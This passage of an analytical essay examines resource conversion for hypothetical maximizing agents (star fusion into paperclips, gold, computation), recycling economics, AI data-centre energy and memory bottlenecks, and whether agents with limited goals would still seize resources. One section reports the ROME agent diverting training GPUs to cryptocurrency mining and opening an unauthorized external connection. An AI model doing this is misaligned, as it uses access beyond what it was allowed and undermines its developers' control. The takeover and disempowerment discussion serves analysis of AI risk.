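No algorithm can make a signal travel faster than light, although a better one may need fewer signals. The limits on which galaxies an agent can reach are less certain, because they assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating as the standard model predicts. Ord says this is not settled science, and a different kind of dark energy could make the distant future very different.

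## Turning stars into paperclips

An agent that wants as many steel paperclips as possible can save much less matter by finding a better algorithm than an agent that wants proofs, because every clip needs about a gram of steel. Steel is iron with a little carbon (around 0.1% in ordinary wire), so the number of clips depends on how much iron the agent can find or make, and very little of the universe is iron.

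### What a supercluster contains

Sandberg and colleagues list the contents of a supercluster 100 megaparsecs across:

| Kind of matter | Mass in kilograms | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | 2.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 84.8% |
| Gas between galaxies | 4.7 × 10⁴⁶ | 14.1% |
| Stars, including dead ones | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 0.83% |
| Gas within galaxies | 8.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 0.26% |
| Black holes | 8.3 × 10⁴³ | 0.025% |
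| Planets and other condensed matter | 3.9 × 10⁴² | 0.0012% |

Dark matter, which astronomers detect only through its gravity, is no more useful for building paperclips than for building computers. Planets and other condensed matter are the easiest to use. If a third of that matter were iron, as in the Earth, it would yield about 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ paperclips.

Stars hold only about 5% of the matter an agent could build with. About 93% is gas between the galaxies, at an average density of less than two hydrogen atoms per cubic metre. The gas needed for one paperclip fills a cube 69,000 kilometres on a side. This gas is roughly three quarters hydrogen and one quarter helium by mass, so the agent would also have to turn these elements into iron. If it could convert all the ordinary matter outside black holes, it would get about 5 × 10⁴⁹ paperclips, nearly 40,000 times as many as from the planets.

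The amount of useful matter in an object therefore depends on whether the agent can change one element into another. Bostrom writes in a footnote that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources". An adult's body contains three or four grams of iron, so an agent limited to chemistry could make three or four paperclips from the body, while an agent that could fuse atomic nuclei could make about 70,000.

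### Making iron releases energy

An atomic nucleus has less mass than its protons and neutrons have separately. The missing mass, multiplied by the speed of light squared, is the binding energy, the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart. Fifty-six hydrogen atoms have a mass of 56.438 atomic units, and one atom of iron-56 has a mass of 55.935. Turning the hydrogen into iron, which also means turning 30 of the protons into neutrons, therefore releases 0.89% of the hydrogen's mass as energy.

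Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into iron releases 8 × 10¹⁴ joules, roughly 27 million times the heat from burning a kilogram of coal. Four fifths of this energy comes from the first step, in which hydrogen becomes helium. Some of it escapes as neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. Chemically extracting iron from its ore takes very little energy by comparison, with a minimum of about 7 × 10⁶ joules per kilogram of iron.

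This paperclip factory would therefore produce energy as it ran, but its reactors would be the hardest part to build. Massive stars fuse silicon and similar elements into nickel only at around three billion kelvin, and the nickel then decays into iron within months. Nobody has built a machine that carries out this fusion in bulk.

Nuclear reactions can't extract energy from iron because no other nucleus has less mass per proton or neutron. Nuclei much heavier than iron are less tightly bound, so making them from iron takes energy. The average mass per particle is 0.99983 atomic units in gold and 0.99884 in iron. The difference is about 0.1% of the gold's mass, equivalent to 8.9 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram. A one-gigawatt power station would have to run for 25 hours, with perfect efficiency, to make one kilogram of gold from iron. Humanity's annual energy use would make about 7,000 tonnes,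 roughly twice what mines produce in a year.

Carbon nuclei are lighter than iron nuclei but, like gold nuclei, less tightly bound. Making a kilogram of carbon from iron would take about 10¹⁴ joules, slightly more than making a kilogram of gold.

### Four agents and one star

Suppose four agents each find a star with the mass of the Sun, made of three parts hydrogen to one part helium. One wants iron, one gold, one diamonds, and one only computation.

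| Goal | What the agent makes | Energy released, in joules |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.97 × 10³⁰ kg of iron | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Gold | 1.98 × 10³⁰ kg of gold | 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Diamond | 1.98 × 10³⁰ kg of carbon | 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Computation, using fusion | heat, with iron as ash | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Computation, using all the mass | radiation | 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ |

Even the gold maximizer gains energy overall, because it starts from hydrogen. Turning iron into gold takes energy, but fusing hydrogen into iron first releases about nine times as much, so the agent would have energy left over even if it wasted most of what it used to make the gold. A gold maximizer that had only an iron planet would need energy from elsewhere.

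The diamond maximizer could start by collecting the carbon that already exists. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that carbon makes up 0.46% of ordinary matter, which would also be more than enough for the paperclip agent's steel. To turn the rest of the matter into carbon, the diamond maximizer would have to stop the fusion in its reactors at carbon.

If fusion is the best available technology, the iron maximizer and the computing agent would use the star in nearly the same way. The iron maximizer wants the iron that fusion leaves behind, and the computing agent wants the energy that fusion releases, so they could share one star with little conflict, except over the matter needed for the computer. They become rivals once the computing agent can turn iron into energy, because that would give it about 140 times as much energy to compute with and leave no iron. Two agents that both want matter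 may therefore compete for it only once their technology is advanced enough.

The iron maximizer would have to get rid of most of the energy. If its factories released heat no faster than the Sun now shines, they would take about 100 billion years to convert the star. A larger surface could radiate the heat faster, but it would use matter and space. The agent would also need space to store the clips in many billions of separate heaps, because gravity would crush a single heap into a white dwarf about the size of the Earth, in which no paperclip would keep its shape. Extra energy is therefore of little use to this agent at home, but it could still make nearly a thousand more clips from each extra kilogram of hydrogen.

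### Energy rarely turns back into matter

Physicists know of ways to turn much more than 0.9% of a mass into energy. In theory, matter spiralling into a rapidly spinning black hole can release up to about 42% of its mass as energy before it falls in, and the hole should slowly radiate away the rest. For a hole with the mass of the Sun, that would take about 10⁶⁷ years.

Turning energy into matter is much harder. When particles collide with enough energy, new protons and neutrons can appear, but always with an equal number of antiprotons and antineutrons. A particle and its antiparticle destroy each other when they meet. Physicists track the balance with the baryon number, which adds one for each proton or neutron and subtracts one for each of their antiparticles. Physicists have never observed a change in the total.

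Making a kilogram of ordinary matter thus means making a kilogram of antimatter too, and takes at least 1.8 × 10¹⁷ joules. If the agent got this energy by destroying ordinary matter, each kilogram destroyed would yield at most half a kilogram of matter and half a kilogram of antimatter, so the agent would end up with fewer paperclips. Fusion is a better source of energy because it doesn't reduce the number of protons and neutrons. But even using all the energy from fusing the star would add only about 0.4% to the agent's iron supply.

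For an agent that relies on known sources of energy, then, ordinary matter is in effect a fixed stock. Three possible exceptions show how much this depends on physics and on the wording of the goal:

- If dark matter particles can annihilate each other, as Sandberg and colleagues allow, an agent that captured all the energy could make about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms of ordinary matter from the supercluster's dark matter. That is nearly three times as much as the supercluster contains now. Nobody knows whether dark matter behaves like this.
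- The same process would make an equal mass of antimatter. An agent whose goal counts clips of anti-iron as steel paperclips could keep both kinds, as long as they never touched. Another agent could drop the antimatter into a black hole and slowly get its energy back as radiation.
- Theory allows the baryon number to change at temperatures above about 10¹⁵ kelvin, but nobody has observed this or shown how to use it.

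Whether an agent needs matter or energy also affects what it would protect. Black holes swallow about 2.5% of the matter that goes into forming stars. Sandberg and colleagues point out that an agent may still be able to extract the energy, but the ordinary matter is permanently lost. A paperclip maximizer therefore has a reason to stop stars of more than about 25 solar masses from forming, while a computing agent with good technology may not. One proposed method is to scatter dust in the gas clouds where stars form, so that the clouds cool quickly and break into smaller pieces. The dust would need to be only about a hundred-thousandth as dense as the gas.

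By contrast, the paperclip maximizer could let the stars shine. Starlight carries away energy that the maximizer has in excess, and fusion moves hydrogen part of the way towards iron. After a trillion years, according to Sandberg and colleagues, ordinary matter will be about 20% hydrogen, 60% helium and 20% heavier elements.

Gas also escapes from galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues consider enclosing a Milky Way-sized galaxy in a balloon of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The balloon would weigh as much as 1.8 million Suns. Because carbon is rare, the agent would have to sift about 400 million solar masses of material or fuse several million solar masses into carbon. The balloon would save only about ten times its own weight in gas, so they doubt it would be worthwhile.

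### The cost of moving it

Lifting a kilogram from the surface of the Sun into deep space takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, 0.03% of the energy the agent would get by fusing it. Lifting a kilogram from a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, takes around 1.7 × 10¹⁶ joules. Fusing 27 kilograms of gas would supply that much, so the agent could use its spare energy to get more matter from neutron stars.

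Collecting the gas between galaxies takes little energy but a lot of time. Accelerating a kilogram of this gas to 1,000 kilometres a second takes less than a thousandth of the energy that fusing it would release. At that speed, the gas needs three billion years to travel ten million light years.

Over longer distances the agent, like the builders of the supercluster computer, would have to throw away part of each galaxy's mass as exhaust to bring in the rest. If the cargo must reach a speed of β and the exhaust leaves at a speed of u, both as fractions of the speed of light, the share of the mass that arrives is

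[(1 − β)/(1 + β)]^(1/2u)

Sandberg and colleagues assume that the exhaust is light, the best possible, for which u is 1, and that the agent's spacecraft travel to each galaxy at almost the speed of light. When they reached a galaxy now 3.3 billion light years away, it would be receding so fast that its matter would need a β of about 0.28 to come back, and about 75% of that matter would arrive. For a galaxy twice as far away, β is about 0.70 and 42% would arrive. Nothing could come back from beyond 8.2 billion light years.

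Exhaust made of light requires turning matter entirely into radiation. Fusing the gas could drive the exhaust at no more than about 12% of the speed of light. At that speed (u = 0.12), the shares fall to 9% and less than 0.1%, so the agent would have to expel most of its potential paperclip material as exhaust to bring home the rest.

A computing agent could also convert distant matter into radiation where it is and beam half of it inwards, perhaps to a black hole that would store the energy. The other half has to go outwards to balance the momentum. The light would lose energy on the way as the expansion of the universe stretched it. This method is no use to the paperclip agent, which needs the atoms.

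But the paperclip agent doesn't need to bring anything home. Its goal says nothing about where the clips should be, so it can send out small factories and leave the iron where they make it. What matters then is how far the factories can get before the expansion puts the remaining galaxies out of reach:

| Speed of the spacecraft | Mass within reach, in kilograms | Number of superclusters' worth |
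|---|---|---|
| 50% of the speed of light | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1,900 |
| 80% of the speed of light | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ | 12,700 |
| 99% of the speed of light | 2.3 × 10⁵² | 68,600 |

An agent that travels at 99% of the speed of light instead of 50% can reach 36 times as much matter. Spare energy is therefore much better used for travelling faster than for making new atoms.

### Can energy replace matter on Earth?

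People can't change one element into another in bulk, so they have to treat each element as a separate stock. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether enough energy would make these stocks last indefinitely. One side drew on Robert Solow's 1974 growth model, in which manufactured capital could replace natural resources without limit under certain conditions.

In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation*, Georgescu-Roegen (1979) argued that "matter matters, too", against what he called the energetic dogma, the view that only energy is scarce. Coins lose a little metal as they change hands, and moving parts wear away as dust. He proposed, as a fourth law of thermodynamics, that a system which exchanges energy but not matter with its surroundings can never recover everything it scatters in this way. If this were true, the Earth could not recycle its metals for ever, even with unlimited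 sunlight.

The physicist and economist Robert Ayres denied that there is such a law. In *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth* (1999), he argued that total recycling is possible in principle if a society has free energy from outside and a large stockpile of inactive material. Suppose a society keeps 100 tonnes of copper in use and scatters 10 tonnes of it each year. If its recovery plants can collect 1% of the scattered copper each year, the waste will settle at 1,000 tonnes, because at that level the plants recover as much as people lose. The society therefore needs 1,100 tonnes of copper to keep 100 in use. With more energy it might recover 10% a year, and the waste would settle at 100 tonnes, so the extra energy would reduce the copper it needs by 900 tonnes.

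The second law of thermodynamics supports Ayres on the question of principle. Scattering a metal raises its entropy, and work can reverse that. For a substance that makes up a fraction x of the atoms in a mixture, the least work needed to extract one mole is

RT ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At 25 °C, each tenfold dilution adds only 5.7 kilojoules per mole, or about 100 kilojoules for a kilogram of iron. The cost rises without end as the last traces become more dilute, but so slowly that the total for recovering the whole amount stays finite. The atoms themselves don't wear out.

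Real processes use far more energy than this minimum. Common rock contains about 20 grams of lead per tonne, and separating it takes at least about 0.16 gigajoules per tonne of lead. *On the Practical Limits to Substitution* (Ayres, 2005) gives a figure of about 400,000 gigajoules per tonne, which is 2.5 million times the minimum and 40,000 times the energy needed to get lead from today's ores. In ore, the lead forms minerals that machines can separate from the rest. In common rock, single atoms of lead sit inside the crystals of other minerals, so a plant would have to take apart 50 tonnes of rock for each kilogram of lead. The energy needed in practice therefore rises roughly in proportion to the dilution, while the theoretical minimum rises only with its logarithm.

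The world uses around 12 million tonnes of lead a year. Extracting that much from common rock would take about eight times humanity's current total energy use. Georgescu-Roegen was right that a plan to replace lost materials with energy can fail long before anyone reaches a thermodynamic limit, though he was wrong to treat the scattering of materials as a law of nature.

Lead is the metal that people recycle best. According to Scientific American's *Recycling Reality*, almost all of it goes from one battery to the next, because it is poisonous, is strictly regulated and has one main use. Most elements are recycled far less, though every metal can in principle be recycled endlessly. Ayres, Holmberg and Andersson (2001), in *Materials and the Global Environment*, call total recycling a very distant goal and add that even the biosphere has not achieved it. *The Role of Energy and Entropy in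 Economic Thought* (2026) continues the debate by defending Georgescu-Roegen's approach as a way to expose what economists assume about substitution.

Ayres concluded that the pessimists are probably closer to the truth, but "for the wrong reasons". One of his own reasons, that industry has no substitute for fossil hydrocarbons as chemical building blocks, rested on the mistaken claim that only photosynthesis could make such compounds from carbon dioxide. Chemists have known since the early twentieth century how to make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen, and electricity can produce the hydrogen from water. This process mostly requires energy, so the example counts in favour of substitution.

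Ayres's other example, phosphorus, is more convincing. Every living thing needs it, and nothing can replace it. People mine it from one main kind of rock, turn it into fertilizer and spread it on fields, where the soil soon locks it into compounds that plants can't use. Ayres thought the ore would last a couple of hundred years and suggested engineering organisms to free the trapped phosphorus. Adding a proton to a silicon-30 nucleus also makes phosphorus and releases energy, but nobody can do that by the tonne. Farmers therefore depend on a fixed stock of phosphorus, but an agent with mature technology could make more from other elements, so its only fixed stock would be the total number of protons and neutrons.

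## Turning electricity into computation in today's data centres

Bostrom's claim assumes mature technology, which nobody has yet. AI data centres offer a good test of the claim without that assumption, because their owners have a lot of money and want as much computation as they can get. The owners use specialized chips to turn electricity into arithmetic, then sell the results. Each step has a conversion rate, and at some steps more money or power does not increase output.

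Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was 17% more than in 2024, and consumption by AI-focused centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

### What a megawatt yields

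The research organization Epoch AI estimates the size of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company documents. In the November 2026 edition of its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest site is New Carlisle in Indiana, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The sites may draw less than their capacity, and about one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

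The site with the most power doesn't do the most computing. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). The table below draws on Epoch AI's pages *Colossus 2* (2026), *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Site | Power for computing | H100 equivalents | Energy per 8-bit operation | Capital cost per H100 equivalent |
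|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (Nvidia chips) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ J | $32,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon chips) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹³ J | $48,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei chips) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² J | $79,000 |

A joule powers about 2.5 times as many operations at Colossus 2 as at Horinger. Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by installing more of them and using more electricity, but this is an inefficient substitute for better chips.

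### The distance to the Landauer limit

At 300 K, 946 megawatts would be enough to erase about 3.3 × 10²⁹ bits a second. The chips at Colossus 2 can perform at most 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. Comparing the two numbers requires deciding how many bits an operation erases.

The simplest count is eight bits, because the result of an 8-bit operation overwrites eight bits of memory. Tkachenko (2025) counts the same way in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* and puts the minimum energy for a 32-bit operation at roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The minimum for an 8-bit operation would be 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and Colossus 2 uses about 19 million times as much per operation.

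One could instead count every logic gate. A simple circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has around 300. If each overwrites one bit, the same machine uses only about half a million times the minimum. A reversible computer could do the multiplication while erasing almost nothing, so by that standard the gap has no fixed size.

All these figures make the data centre look more efficient than it is. They are calculated as if every chip ran at its peak rate, which chips seldom do, and they leave out cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI by default adds about 40% for those overheads at a site like this.

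Much of the waste comes from how transistors represent a bit. A chip typically writes a 1 by charging a wire and a 0 by draining the charge away, which turns the stored energy into heat. Charging and draining a short wire once, with a capacitance of one femtofarad at 0.7 volts, takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or 170,000 times the Landauer limit. Chips also use energy to move data between memory and processor.

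Reversible chips would raise and lower the voltage gradually and return most of the charge to the power supply. In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing tested a small demonstration chip that recovered part of its energy this way, but it was far from a processor that could run a large AI model. None of the three data centres in the table uses reversible chips.

Ordinary chips are still improving. According to the summaries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. This implies that the leading sites get about 40% more computation from each joule every year. At that pace, closing a 19-million-fold gap would take about 47 years, although two years of data are a weak basis for such a long projection.

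### A lower bound for neural networks

Running a trained neural network to get an answer is called inference. Tkachenko asks how little energy inference could take on ideal hardware. In his model, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the products. The neuron outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

He argues that the weighted sums have no minimum energy cost, because a signal passing through a suitable medium, such as light through an optical device, could compute them almost reversibly. The step that turns negative totals into zero is irreversible. Tkachenko treats each neuron's state, on or off, as one bit, and counts an erasure whenever that state changes. Let N be the number of neurons and f the average fraction that switch off from one inference to the next. If about as many switch on, the least energy per inference is

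E = 2fN kT ln 2

In negentropy, this is 2fN bits at any temperature.

For a network of a billion neurons in which 5% switch off each time, the bound is 100 million bits, or 2.9 × 10⁻¹³ joules at 300 K. That is less than Colossus 2 uses for a single 8-bit operation. If every neuron has a thousand inputs, a digital computer needs about two trillion operations for the same inference. At Colossus 2's best rate, these operations would use nearly 0.9 joules, three trillion times the bound.

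Refrigeration doesn't avoid this limit, because pumping the heat back into a warm room takes at least as much work as erasing bits at the lower temperature saves.

The bound is less general than Tkachenko suggests. With Bennett's method, a machine could save the negative totals and later clear them by reversing the computation, without erasing any information. The bound therefore applies only to networks that discard their earlier states. It may be too low even for those, since a neuron that replaces a negative number with zero loses the number's size as well as its sign.

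### From operations to paid work

Customers pay for finished tasks, and the number of operations behind a task can vary enormously. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, separates the contributions of hardware and algorithm. Let F be the hardware's overhead, meaning the energy it uses divided by the Landauer minimum for the erasures a task requires. Let α be the most intelligence, scored as performance on a set of tasks, that each erasure can yield. Over a period τ, the power needed per unit of intelligence is then at least

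F kT ln 2 / (ατ)

An engineer can lower this by reducing F, and a programmer by increasing α. The formula depends on the assumption that intelligence requires erasure. Perrier assumes this because planning involves comparing possible futures and overwriting memory, though he says it is unclear how far the assumption generalizes. Reversible computing is a strong reason to doubt the assumption.

Engineers and programmers have recently cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA. Total consumption has still grown, partly because people have taken up more demanding uses. Generating video or having an AI agent carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

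Revenue has grown faster than electricity use. Over the past year, according to the IEA, the major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. Given the 50% rise in electricity use by AI-focused data centres, this suggests that each kilowatt-hour brought in about three times as much revenue as before, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same companies or dates. Customers have so far bought the extra computation, as the unlimited reading would predict, but this is little evidence of what would happen at a thousand times the present scale.

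The electricity is cheap compared with the equipment. At an assumed price of six cents per kilowatt-hour, running Colossus 2's computing hardware at full power for a year would cost about $500 million. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion, or about $7.2 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Doubling the price of electricity would increase the combined yearly cost by only about 6%.

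Companies are spending heavily on this equipment. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Together they plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year.

Finance could become a constraint. The IEA says that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, which makes it sensitive to the mood of investors. But Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The latest change in Microsoft's plans fits that view. Fitzgerald reports that the company cut its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so it had money that it couldn't yet spend on computation.

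### Why doubling the power can add nothing

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Suppose that each processor in a data centre needs eight stacks and, with its share of the server, two kilowatts of power. The number of processors that can run is the smallest of these three quantities:

- the power supply divided by two kilowatts
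- the number of processors
- the number of memory stacks divided by eight

With 100 megawatts, 50,000 processors and 400,000 memory stacks, everything is in use. Doubling the power supply adds no computation, because there are no more processors to run. Doubling the processors as well adds nothing, because the new ones have no memory. The owner has to double all three to double the output. Economists call this production in fixed proportions, and the input in shortest supply is the bottleneck.

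This owner would gain from an extra megawatt only by selling it, but eight more memory stacks could be very valuable to an owner with a spare processor and the power to run it.

Memory is a bottleneck. The IEA says that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory developed within about six months and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. More electricity can't relieve it, because making the memory takes specialized factories and people who know how to run them.

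Removing one bottleneck often reveals another. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's computation per gigabyte of memory will rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia, but its chips would provide only about 11% as much computation because each gigabyte would be paired with a much weaker processor.

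The proportions are less rigid over longer periods, because engineers can design chips that need less memory or power, and programmers can find methods that need fewer operations. The fixed-proportions example describes what an owner can do this month with existing equipment, a situation that Bostrom's condition of mature technology excludes.

### Power in the right place at the right time

The world produces far more electricity than data centres use, but a data centre in Tennessee can't use electricity produced in Norway, or even electricity from a nearby power station until someone connects it. The IEA describes slow grid connections as a constraint on data-centre developers in the United States, many of whom plan to generate power on site from natural gas.

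Colossus 2, for example, had no power from a utility in May 2026, according to the market tracker Cleanview. Its owner had installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get faster approval. The first 239 megawatts of computing hardware were running in October 2025, about eight months after workers began clearing land. The equivalent first stage at Horinger took twenty months and provided 42 megawatts.

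On-site generation saves time but takes more equipment and money. When a power station fails, the grid can draw on many others, but an isolated site needs its own spare generators. The IEA calculates that the site's generating capacity has to exceed demand by 30% to 70%, so a site that needs 100 megawatts must install 130 to 170. The extra spending may be worthwhile for an owner whose expensive chips would otherwise sit idle, since electricity is a small part of the total cost.

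The exchange works only while turbines are available. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than waiting for the grid. It also found that the share prices of turbine makers and electrical manufacturers have become more closely linked to AI, while energy companies in general have had no comparable boost. Investors seem to expect the shortage to be in the equipment that makes energy usable at a particular site.

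The power an AI data centre draws can repeatedly swing by more than half the centre's rated capacity in less than a second. A generator that can meet the average demand may be unable to follow these swings, so owners add batteries, which store energy during lulls and release it during peaks.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency mining can also turn computing power into money without a customer. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent called ROME, during training the agent diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining and opened an unauthorized connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. The agent wasn't prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

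The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack. They then matched the firewall's alerts to times when ROME was calling tools and running code, which is good evidence that the agent caused the alerts. The case shows that a system in training can redirect computing power to a use nobody requested.

The incident is much weaker evidence that ROME wanted resources. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links it to convergent instrumental goals, and the developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training. But they don't identify anything ROME stood to gain from the coins. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a route to a higher reward, but the developers' account doesn't mention any reward for mining. ROME might have been reproducing commands it had learned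 from examples. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the agent's task and see whether it mines more often when money would help.

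## Goals tied to one place, one object or one date

Data centre owners want more computation because they can sell it. Bostrom argues that even an agent whose goal seems to need very little, such as one that cares only about its home planet or only about having exactly 32 paperclips, would not leave the rest of the universe alone.

### A small goal in a large universe

The agent that cares only about its home planet can use distant matter to build defences, and also to build computers that work out better ways to use the resources at home. The agent with 32 paperclips can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it gathers resources to keep testing.

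Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a 1% chance of losing what it values, and that each tenfold increase in its resources makes that risk ten times smaller. The first increase gains it 0.9 percentage points, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. The gains never reach zero, but together they can't exceed one percentage point, so the rest of the universe can't be worth more than that to this agent.

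Each expansion may also bring a danger of its own, such as a self-copying probe that develops a fault and attacks the home planet. If that danger is 0.05 percentage points each time, the first two expansions are worthwhile and the third isn't, so the agent stops at a hundred times its original resources. If the danger is one in a million, the agent stops after four expansions, at ten thousand times. An agent that began with the mass of the Earth would need more than 22 expansions to use a whole supercluster, and the twenty-second would be worthwhile only if its danger were below about one in 10²³.

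Bostrom replies that acquiring resources takes less and less effort as technology matures, so the agent might keep optimizing and adding safeguards indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns. This is a good answer if the agent uses spare resources to acquire more. Using one spare unit to gain three benefits the agent however little it values spare units, because the unit it uses is worth as little to it as each unit it gains.

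He reasons similarly about impatience. An agent that discounts the future by 5% a year gives the benefits of a probe launched in a century less than a hundredth of the weight it would give them today. But it discounts the resources needed for the launch by the same factor, so the launch is still worthwhile.

The reply is weaker against a danger to the planet or the paperclips themselves. If the danger also fell tenfold with each expansion, from 0.05 to 0.005 percentage points and so on, the agent would never have a reason to stop. But a probe that takes few resources to build may still be dangerous, because more copies mean more chances for a fault, and the agent can't closely supervise a probe a thousand light years away. Staying at home is also dangerous, because a rival could collect the resources the agent left and use them against it.

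Bostrom makes exceptions for agents with poor technology or strong rivals, and he adds that an agent unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic questions that nobody fully understands. It might suspect that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and its reasons for expanding would then depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in. In the example, if expanding carried a 1% chance of provoking a rival into destroying the planet, even the first expansion would be a mistake.

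### How much an agent would take

The agent with 32 paperclips keeps testing because no other action would serve its goal better. Thorstad distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent would do, and he also asks how far it would go. He uses the name Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue certain means so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

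Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, so he pursues money to some degree. But very few people try to gain control over all of humanity, and he thinks most would find the prospect unappealing even if they could succeed.

More resources would always help the home-planet agent a little if they came without danger, but with a danger of 0.05 percentage points it would expand only twice. An agent that stops early can still cause a catastrophe. Suppose an agent cares only about one warehouse on Earth and starts with the nearest matter. By the time it has a hundred times the Earth's mass, it may have used up everything on Earth outside the warehouse.

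Slight concern for other places would protect them only if it were strong enough, because the agent, as in the toy universe, takes from a place when it gains more than it thinks is lost there. If it considered the destruction of the Earth as bad as a 0.01-point risk to its warehouse, it would spare the Earth if it needed the planet only for the third expansion, but not if it needed it for the first.

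An agent can also come to want a resource for its own sake. Thorstad describes a system that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Such an agent would still want keys however many chests were open.

Thorstad thinks systems trained on much of human knowledge are unlikely to make this mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it wouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This answer shows that the model could recognize a goal's unstated limits, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could act, especially over a long task.

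### An original and its copies

A replacement is no use to an agent that wants to keep a particular thing. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. He distinguishes valuing something as the particular thing it is from valuing it only for the amount of value it contains. People can also value a thing because of its special relation to them, as Cohen valued an eraser he had carried throughout his academic career. He would have hated to lose it even if he could have replaced it with another of exactly the same worn shape and dingy colour.

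Cohen objected to happily destroying a fine statue to make a slightly better one, because this treats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen and contrasts such objects with money. If you pick up a ten-dollar bill that a stranger dropped, and another blows out of your pocket into the stranger's hands, neither of you has any reason for regret. Free energy is like money in this respect, since nobody has a reason to regret exchanging one joule for another.

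If an agent with mature technology made a copy of a painting that no laboratory test could distinguish from the original, the copy would serve equally well for the goal of having more people enjoy the picture. But if the agent wanted the canvas that the painter worked on, only the original would do. Better materials wouldn't help, because the painter never worked on the copy, and nothing anyone does now can change that.

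The agent could lose track of the original without damaging it. If someone shuffled the two paintings and left no trace of which went where, the agent would have a 50% chance of choosing correctly, and examining the canvases would not improve the odds. Guards and good records are therefore useful to the agent, and it can obtain both with ordinary resources.

Philosophers disagree about why the original matters. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants to maximize value can explain many cases like Cohen's by treating historical significance as valuable in itself, which makes the original worth more than the copy. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also argues that Cohen's cases don't favour his thesis over standard theories of value, but presents a different case as one that does. On either explanation, an agent would keep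 the painting rather than the copy.

The harder choice is between the original and something better. As Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, explains in a review of Cohen's essays, the bias isn't absolute. If an existing object x has an extra value of Δ(x) as the particular thing it is, an agent should replace it with y only when

y − x > Δ(x)

where x and y stand for the value that each object has apart from this extra. Suppose a statue is worth 100 and the extra is 10. The agent should refuse a replacement worth 105 but accept one worth 112. Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste" because it means giving up some value. On this account, though, the statue still has a price.

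Bader objects that this makes the right choice depend on earlier mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly accepts the statue worth 105. That statue now exists, so it gets its own extra 10. The statue worth 112 is only 7 better, so the agent should no longer switch to it, although it should have chosen it at the start. Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status people must respect. An agent that accepted this might refuse to destroy the statue for any amount of value elsewhere, so there would be no exchange rate between them.

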